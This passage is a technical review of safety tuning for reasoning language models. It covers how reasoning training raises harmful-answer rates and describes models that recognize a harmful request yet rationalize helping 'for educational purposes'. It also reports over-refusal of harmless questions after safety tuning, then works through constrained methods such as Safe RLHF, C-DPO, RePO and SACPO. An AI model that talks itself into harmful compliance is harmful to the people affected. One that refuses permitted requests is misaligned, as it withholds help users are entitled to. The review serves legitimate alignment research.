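The second row of the table shows that reasoning training raised average accuracy from 40.76% to 63.40%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.70% to 60.40%. Much of the improvement from safety tuning therefore only recovered safety that the chat model had before reasoning training.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found the same thing in a smaller model. Their paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, reports harmful-answer rates of 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 55.1% for s1.1-7B. Jiang and colleagues reported that the DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was less safe than the original.

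Huang and colleagues suggested that harm rises in proportion to reasoning accuracy, because the most accurate of their three models was also the most harmful and the least accurate was the least harmful. Three models are weak evidence for this. Their comparison for DeepSeek-32B may also use the wrong base model. They give the base as Qwen-32B-Instruct, but Jiang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B, which is not instruction-tuned. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the rise from 16.70% to 50.70% does not measure the effect of reasoning training on that model.

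Training a model on mathematics can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. The best-controlled evidence comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), which compared two versions of a training set of 20,000 mathematics problems. Both had the same questions and final step-by-step solutions, but only one included the long exploratory reasoning that led to the solutions. On three models, training with the long reasoning raised compliance with harmful requests substantially, and training without it raised compliance much less, so the mathematics itself was not the main cause.

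Models trained with long reasoning often rationalize answering harmful requests. They begin with a warning, decide that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then supply the details with caveats. Rule-based detectors found this pattern in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before any training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* hypothesizes that long reasoning examples teach the model to persist, so it treats its own refusal as another obstacle to overcome. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes similar behavior in models that had safety training before they learned to reason. Those models could still recognize that a request was harmful, but they helped anyway.

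If models still recognize harm after reasoning training, some of their earlier safety training must have survived. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* by deleting the weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by its size and the strength of its inputs, first on reasoning data and then on safety data. Harmful answers fell clearly in both models they tried, whereas deleting a random 20% of weights made no difference. They conclude that reasoning training masks the older safety behavior rather than erasing it. But harmful answers might also have fallen because models that lost their ability to reason were worse at giving harmful help.

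Not every kind of reasoning training need do this damage. s1.1 learned by imitating written examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning and earns a reward only when a program can confirm that the final answer is correct. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this method can leave safety intact. They apply the exact solution for KL-penalized training, with correctness as the reward. Let $g$ be the chance that a given line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $s$ the chance that it leads to a safe one. Training then multiplies the probability of each line by $w = e^{g/\beta}$, up to a constant, and the change in average safety is at most

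$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the average both taken over the model's behavior before training. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

I would not rely much on the theorem, because it assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, which is why training on mathematics examples can affect refusals.

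The experiments by Cho and colleagues are better evidence. They report that models trained this way improved at reasoning while keeping or improving their safety on five sets of harmful prompts. But they trained their own models on grade-school arithmetic problems, so those models differ from s1.1-32B in training data as well as method.

A model that reasons well can also be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking) are all reasoning models.

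### The dispute over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues say outright that their results contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who had reported that SafeChain made models safer while preserving their reasoning, and sometimes improved it. The two groups ran quite different experiments:

| | Huang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three with 32 billion parameters | R1-7B and R1-8B, two small DeepSeek models |
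| SafeChain examples | 1,000, all harmful requests | 40,000, of which 55% were harmless requests |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 2 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy tests | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 | AIME24, MATH-500, GSM8K and three coding tests |

Jiang and colleagues used gentler updates and trained their models to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones. Their examples came from R1-70B, a larger model in the same family, so the models already reasoned in a similar style. Huang and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain why DeepSeek-32B, the only model from that family in their own tests, answered just two fewer GPQA questions correctly after safety tuning.

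But the evidence for improved reasoning is weak. On AIME24, R1-8B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after SafeChain training, a gain of eight questions, while R1-7B fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a loss of two. On the coding test HumanEval, R1-7B rose from 39.0% to 63.4%, but Sun and colleagues later measured 89.63% for the same model without safety tuning. Jiang and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, and added a penalty on coding tests to keep the models from repeating themselves. Those conditions probably explain the low starting score, and a starting score that is too low can easily hide a loss.

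They also found a clear safety tax when, as a control, they trained both models on the same 40,000 requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which had no long reasoning. R1-7B then gave safe answers to 95.2% of the harmful requests in StrongReject, compared with 53.4% after SafeChain, but its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. The two groups therefore agree that safety examples without reasoning improve safety more and reduce accuracy more than examples with reasoning, but they disagree about whether examples with reasoning reduce accuracy at all.

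Li and colleagues tried SafeChain on the same two small models and found large losses, although they had added reasoning examples to protect accuracy. R1-7B fell from 92% to 71% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 83% to 70% on MATH-500. On the same tests, R1-8B fell from 88% to 63% and from 81% to 66%. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. SafeChain was also a rival to the method they were proposing, so they had little reason to tune it well. Jiang and colleagues found that R1-7B lost 1.5 points on GSM8K, and the difference between that and a 21-point loss is hard to explain as noise. Nobody has yet repeated both experiments under the same conditions.

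### Measurements from 2026

Several groups have since measured this loss of accuracy while testing ways to reduce it. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data as *Safety Tax*. Training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that reason from written safety policies, cut it to 40.7%. The tests limited the reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so some scores may depend on length as well as ability.

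*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Qwen3 models with LoRA and averaged scores over eight answers to each question to reduce noise. The next table lists these results with the others. Each group used a different mix of tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The row for Li and colleagues shows the average of their two mathematics scores.

| Safety data | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Measured by |
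|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 32.49 | Huang and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | Xie and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | Lee and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal | Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | Lee and colleagues |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 56.31 | Huang and colleagues |
| SafeChain | R1-7B | 87.5 | 70.5 | Li and colleagues |
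| SafeChain | Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 73.93 | Lee and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | Xie and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | R1-7B | 65.50 | 61.46 | Sun and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.62 | Lee and colleagues |

Training on the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered reasoning accuracy by 17 points in one experiment, by 4 in another and not at all in a third. A figure for the safety tax therefore means little without the model and the training settings. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal reduced accuracy less in larger models, but Sun and colleagues found that the loss from STAR-1 rose from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 14 billion.

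Even when safety tuning barely lowers reasoning accuracy, it can make a model give more harmful answers or refuse more harmless questions. On Qwen3-4B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by half a point but raised the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 8.31% to 41.21%. Qwen3-4B was already fairly safe on that test, and the SafeChain examples came from a much less safe model, which may explain the increase. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.18 points, but the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose from 0.8% to 32.0%. On Qwen3-0.6B, that rate rose from 5.2% to 83.6%.

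## How is safety written as a constraint on training?

In most of the safety tuning described so far, researchers trained a model on safe answers without setting a target level of safety, then measured how safe it had become and how much performance it had lost. A developer could instead set a minimum level of safety in advance and look for the most helpful model that reaches it. Almost all the evidence on such methods concerns helpfulness, not reasoning accuracy.

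Let $r(x,y)$ be the helpfulness reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $g(x,y)$ be a safety score that is higher for safer answers. Wachi and colleagues write the developer's problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\big]\ge b$$

Training maximizes the same quantity as in ordinary RLHF, with the added condition that average safety must be at least $b$, a threshold the developer chooses.

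### The price of safety

Training algorithms maximize a single number, so the condition has to become part of that number. Write $R(\pi)$ for helpfulness minus the KL penalty and $G(\pi)$ for average safety. The Lagrangian combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(G(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly safety affects a model's score $L$. The score falls by $\lambda$ for every point by which the model's average safety is below $b$, and rises by $\lambda$ for every point above it. The aim is to take each model's lowest $L$ over all allowed values of $\lambda$, and find the model for which this lowest score is highest. If a model misses the threshold, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score arbitrarily low, so it can't be the solution. If it meets the threshold, its lowest score is $R(\pi)$. The solution is therefore the most helpful model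 that meets the safety threshold.

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is a constant, and the rest is ordinary KL-penalized training with the reward $r+\lambda g$. Existing methods can handle this training, so the remaining problem is finding the right $\lambda$.

Wachi and colleagues show that a right value of $\lambda$ exists under the Slater condition, which requires at least one possible model to exceed the safety threshold by some margin. This is usually easy to satisfy, because a model that refuses anything risky is enough. The condition gives strong duality, so one can choose $\lambda$ first and the model second without changing the best achievable result. It also puts an upper bound on $\lambda$. If the cautious model exceeds the threshold by 5 points and scores 10 points lower on $R$ than the best acceptable model, the right $\lambda$ is at most 10/5 = 2.

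The proof assumes the model can assign any probabilities to its answers. A real network can represent only some of those assignments, so the result can guide training but does not guarantee its outcome.

A developer who picks $\lambda$ by hand chooses how much helpfulness to give up for each point of safety, but not how safe the model will be. Suppose the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. The risky answer scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and the cautious answer scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. If the developer wants average safety of at least 0.8, the trained model must give the cautious answer at least 90% of the time.

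With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$, the exact solution gives the cautious answer only 73% of the time, and average safety is 0.46. With the same $\lambda$ and $\beta=0.1$, the model almost never gives the risky answer, so it gives up more helpfulness than the threshold requires. The correct values of $\lambda$ are about 1.6 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, and rescaling either score would change them. Wachi and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of fixing $\lambda$ and expecting to solve the constrained problem.

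### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The method starts with labels from crowdworkers, who marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Labels were more consistent when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

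The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness labels train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, so cost is safety with the sign reversed. Rankings alone would not be enough here, because the Bradley-Terry model would fit them equally well with 100 added to every cost, and a limit of zero would then mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore use the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point. For one pair of answers, the loss is

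$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost, and the other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead.

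The last step is PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that alternates between updating the model and updating the price. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. PPO then adjusts the language model to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a high price doesn't make the updates too large. The price changes by the rule

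$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the amount by which a running average of cost exceeds the limit. Answers that are too harmful on average push the price up, and it falls again once they are safe enough. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01, so an average cost 5 points over the limit would have raised $\lambda$ by about 5% in one update.

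Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. In each round they labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and used the previous round's model as the reference. Before the second and third rounds, they also looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. For example, when they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it refused but then compared knives with guns. They tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 for these two rounds.

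### What Safe RLHF achieved

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human raters also compared the models' answers in pairs. Based on these comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo scores were 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Since Beaver-v3 was better on both, Alpaca-7B was evidently well inside the Pareto frontier.

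To find out whether adjusting $\lambda$ helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF when evaluated by GPT-4. These results are good evidence that searching for $\lambda$ beats a rough guess, but weaker evidence that a changing $\lambda$ is better in itself, because strong duality implies that some fixed weight would do equally well in theory, and the experiment tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

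The harmfulness results also don't show whether the model refuses too many harmless requests. Dai and colleagues took their evaluation prompts from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and their own attacks, and did not report a separate refusal rate for harmless requests. Wachi and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, say that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers.

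Safe RLHF is also more expensive and difficult to run than ordinary RLHF. It adds a cost model and estimates of future cost for PPO, and each round requires new human labels. Adjusting the weight on the safety penalty during training adds another source of instability.

The constraint is also only as reliable as the cost model. In tests, the first round's cost model correctly classified 95.62% of answers as safe or unsafe, but accuracy fell to about 85% for the second and third rounds' models. A language model can therefore meet the limit on measured cost while giving more harmful answers than the limit is meant to allow.

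Later work has tried to provide stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that provably converge and don't need a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that every version of the model run during training must satisfy the constraint. Safe RLHF doesn't meet this requirement because it increases the penalty only after the average cost has exceeded the limit.

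### MODPO and C-DPO

DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but its loss handles only one kind of preference at a time. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, brings in a second kind through a reward model. In their safety experiments, they first trained a reward model $r_h$ on harmlessness comparisons. They then trained the language model on helpfulness comparisons with this loss for each pair:

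$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{a}\big[\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-(1-a)\big(r_h(y_w)-r_h(y_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

As in DPO, $\hat r$ is the scaled change in an answer's log-probability, but $y_w$ is now the more helpful answer. Helpfulness has weight $a$ and harmlessness has weight $1-a$.

When $a=1$, this is ordinary DPO. At lower values, the harmlessness scores adjust each comparison. If the more helpful answer is also more harmful, training favors it less, and may favor the other answer. With ideal data and training, the result is the same model that reinforcement learning would produce by maximizing the weighted sum of the two rewards. The weight of safety relative to helpfulness is then $\lambda=(1-a)/a$, so a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 4.

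MODPO applies the penalty from the constrained problem but has no safety threshold, so the developer has to train a separate model for each weight, measure how safe each one is, and choose among them. It also still needs the harmlessness reward model, although the same one can be used for every weight.

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with reinforcement learning on the same weighted rewards. MODPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges. Training each language model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. In a test with simulated labels, reinforcement learning was slightly better at harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to find. MODPO also beat a version of DPO that trained on both sets of preferences at once. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to learning one objective at a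 time, an idea that SACPO takes further. They did not test mathematical reasoning.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the threshold on average cost. Its method, C-DPO, starts with a value of $\lambda$ and scores every answer in the dataset as its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. It draws new preference labels from those scores and trains a model on them with DPO. It then raises $\lambda$ if the trained model's average cost is over the threshold, lowers it if the cost is under, and repeats the process with new labels.

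Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 10, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −5. When $\lambda=0$, the first answer scores 3 points higher and is preferred in about 95% of the new labels. When $\lambda=0.4$, it scores 3 points lower and is preferred in about 5%. Because the preferred answer can change with $\lambda$, C-DPO has to relabel the data and train again whenever $\lambda$ changes. Relabelling also requires both a reward model and a cost model, which makes C-DPO less simple than DPO.

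Liu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 prompts, with five answers to each and a cost limit of 0:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

DPO alone raised both helpfulness and harm. C-DPO with $\lambda=1$ was much more helpful than Beaver-v1 and only slightly less safe. The base model may explain some of the difference, because C-DPO started from Llama-2-7B and Beaver-v1 from the older LLaMA-7B.

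Liu and colleagues consider the $\lambda=0.4$ model the best because it is the more helpful of their two constrained models and its average cost is still under the limit. But the costs of individual answers varied widely. If their distribution were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the answers would have a cost above zero and count as unsafe.

### When cautious answers offset unsafe ones

An average constraint allows very cautious answers to some prompts to make up for unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

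In their example, the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The first prompt might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model sternly refuses to answer. The second might ask how to gas someone in a closed room, and the model helps. The average cost is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, so Safe RLHF would lower $\lambda$ and concentrate on helpfulness.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of −3, the model could still help with the gassing and comply by making its answer about cleaning products even more cautious, which would lower that answer's cost to −11. A constraint on the average can therefore encourage over-refusal while leaving harmful answers in place.

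Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the costs above zero. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]=0$$

No term in this average can be negative, so the average is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, so the model can lower the average only by changing its answer about gassing. It can give a fuller answer about cleaning products without penalty, as long as that answer's cost stays at or below zero.

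RePO uses cost to separate the safe answers in each batch from the unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows whenever there are unsafe answers and never decreases, though Peng and colleagues cap it. They don't treat it as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because the Slater condition fails here. The condition requires a model that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, but the average violation can't go below zero. Raising the penalty also can't make training fully meet the requirement, since a language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

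Peng and colleagues tested safety compensation directly by choosing training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with an average constraint did not make the model safer. At the end, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few when the model was trained with RePO. They repeated the training with five random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in one run.

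Peng and colleagues presented RePO at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In the 2024 version of the paper, the main results were:

| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
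| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced the safest models by every measure. However, the cost model's ratings are biased toward RePO and Safe RLHF, because it also guided their training. It rated 96.08% of RePO's answers safe, which is about the limit of its precision, since it misclassifies roughly 4% of answers. GPT-4o is more independent, and it rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. Those answers were mostly to prompts from other datasets, many of them deliberately malicious, so RePO still left the model unsafe on a substantial share of prompts outside its training data.

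The comparison between RePO and Safe RLHF changed more than the penalty, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a test of the new penalty alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, the learning rate was two and a half times as high for RePO. The SACPO result for the same model shows the danger of a fixed $\lambda$. Peng and colleagues reused settings from Wachi and colleagues, whose published Alpaca-7B model had an average cost well below zero, but the average cost on Llama-3.2-3B stayed above zero.

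Counting each unsafe answer separately also has a disadvantage. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which applies a fixed penalty to average cost, argues that enforcing safety on every answer makes training brittle because the worst violation then drives it. RePO avoids the most extreme version of this by averaging the violations, but it is still sensitive to mistakes in the cost model. If the cost model gives a harmless answer a positive cost, RePO penalizes that answer no matter how safe the others are, which could teach the language model to refuse harmless requests. Peng and colleagues could easily have missed this, because their tests did not count such refusals.

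## How does SACPO align a model in two steps?

Safe RLHF, MODPO and C-DPO all combine helpfulness and safety in one training objective, so each needs at least one extra model to turn human judgements into numbers. With SACPO, a developer first trains the model on helpfulness data with an ordinary preference loss such as DPO. The developer then trains on safety data with a different KL penalty, using the model from the first stage as the reference model. Wachi and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the model that joint training would give, provided both stages reach their exact solutions and the second penalty has the right size.

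### Why two stages can equal one

The proof depends on the exact solution of KL-penalized training, so it helps to see why that solution is the best one. For any score $f$, write it as $\pi_f(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\beta)/Z_f(x)$. For a single prompt, the quantity that training maximizes then equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\beta\log Z_f(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_f\big]$$

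The first term on the right does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi_f$.

Strong duality turns the constrained problem into ordinary KL-penalized training with the score $r+\lambda^{*}g$, where $\lambda^{*}$ is the right value of the safety multiplier. Substituting that score for $f$ gives

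$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)}_{\text{helpfulness training}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^{*}g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt". The part over the brace is, up to such a factor, the exact solution of training for helpfulness alone. With $\pi_r$ as the name for that solution, the formula becomes

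$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{g(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda^{*}}\Big),\qquad Y(x)=\frac{Z_{r+\lambda^{*}g}(x)}{Z_r(x)}$$

This is Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues. It has the same form as the exact solution at the start, but with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $g$ as the score and $\beta/\lambda^{*}$ as the penalty. A developer can therefore get $\pi^{*}$ by taking the helpful model and training it again for safety alone:

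$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\big]-\frac{\beta}{\lambda^{*}}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big]$$

The change of reference model is essential because the second stage has no helpfulness data, so the reference is its only source of information about helpfulness. If a developer started the second stage from the helpful model but still penalized drift from the original SFT model, the exact solution would be $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\lambda^{*}g/\beta)$, rescaled. This is the solution for training on safety alone, so the helpfulness stage would have no effect on it.

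In theory, the order of the stages makes no difference, because multiplying by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and by $\exp(\lambda^{*}g/\beta)$ gives the same product in either order. This holds only if the penalty stays $\beta$ for helpfulness and $\beta/\lambda^{*}$ for safety in both orders. Wachi and colleagues trained four models with DPO for safety first and four for helpfulness first, but only one from each group used matching penalties (0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety). The theorem doesn't imply that any of the other models should agree.

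The argument also extends to several safety scores, such as one for toxic content and one for political bias. Each score has its own multiplier and adds another exponential factor, so each can have its own stage. Wachi and colleagues suggest the variety of a model's answers as another score, but the theorem doesn't cover that directly, because $g$ must be a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, and variety depends on the probabilities that training is changing.

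### A worked example

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model has only three possible answers. It can refuse, give safe household advice, or give that advice with instructions for producing gas. In that order, the answers score 0, 1 and 1.5 for helpfulness and 1, 1 and −1 for safety. The reference model gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and $\beta=1$.

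The helpfulness stage multiplies these probabilities by $e^{0}=1$, $e^{1}\approx2.72$ and $e^{1.5}\approx4.48$. The products are 0.20, 0.82 and 2.24, and dividing by their total of 3.26 gives the second row of the table. With $\lambda=1$, the safety stage multiplies the first two probabilities in that row by 2.72 and the third by $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, then divides by the new total. With $\lambda=2$, the factors are 7.39 and 0.14.

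| Model | Refusal | Safe advice | Harmful instructions | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After the helpfulness stage | 6.1% | 25.0% | 68.8% | 1.28 | −0.38 |
| After the safety stage, $\lambda=1$ | 15.2% | 61.8% | 23.0% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| After the safety stage, $\lambda=2$ | 18.9% | 77.2% | 3.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |

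The helpfulness stage makes the model less safe, because the harmful answer is also the most helpful one. The safety stage then makes the model safer than it was before the helpfulness stage, but reduces its helpfulness somewhat.

Reversing the order with $\lambda=1$ gives a quite different model after the first step. Safety training alone produces 35.2% refusals, 52.8% safe advice and 11.9% harmful instructions. Helpfulness training then multiplies these by 1, 2.72 and 4.48. After rescaling, the results are 15.2%, 61.8% and 23.0%, exactly the same as in the original order.

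The safety stage also raises refusals, from 6.1% to 15.2% and then 18.9%. The refusal and the safe advice have the same safety score, so the second stage multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The model remains about four times as likely to give the safe advice as to refuse, which means refusals never exceed 19.7%, however large $\lambda$ becomes.

That limit disappears if labellers rate refusals as even slightly safer than safe, useful answers. If the refusal scored 1.5 for safety and the advice still scored 1, the model would refuse 39% of the time at $\lambda=2$ and 75% at $\lambda=5$. SACPO's second stage can therefore still teach over-refusal, depending on how labellers compare the two kinds of response.

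### Why the penalty has to be reverse KL

The derivation splits $\exp(r/\beta+\lambda g/\beta)$ into two factors, one for each stage. Wachi and colleagues point out that this split works only because the penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which RLHF and DPO also use. This divergence averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model being trained.

The forward KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's answers instead. With that penalty, the exact solution for a score $f$ is

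$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\beta}{\nu(x)-f(x,y)}$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The score is now in a denominator. Dividing once by a quantity that contains $r$ and again by one that contains $g$ is not the same as dividing by a single quantity that contains their sum.

In the cleaning-products example with $\lambda=1$, joint training with forward KL produces a model that gives harmful instructions 25% of the time. Training for helpfulness first and safety second raises the rate to 27%, and the opposite order raises it to 37%. With reverse KL, the rate is 23% for all three procedures. Developers can still train in stages with a divergence other than reverse KL, but the theorem no longer justifies doing so, and the order of the stages matters even when training is perfect.

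### The algorithm

In practice, SACPO has three steps:

1. Start from the SFT model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and choose a penalty $\beta$.
2. Choose a loss that suits the helpfulness data, such as DPO or KTO. Train with reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and penalty $\beta$ to get $\pi_r$.
3. Keep a frozen copy of $\pi_r$ as the new reference. Choose a loss that suits the safety data, and train with penalty $\beta/\lambda$.

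If the third step uses DPO, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of safety comparisons, $y_w$ is the safer answer and $y_l$ the less safe one. Only the reference model, the penalty and the data differ from ordinary DPO, so existing DPO software can run it unchanged. Training never computes $r$ or $g$, because $Y(x)$ cancels here just as $Z(x)$ does in ordinary DPO.

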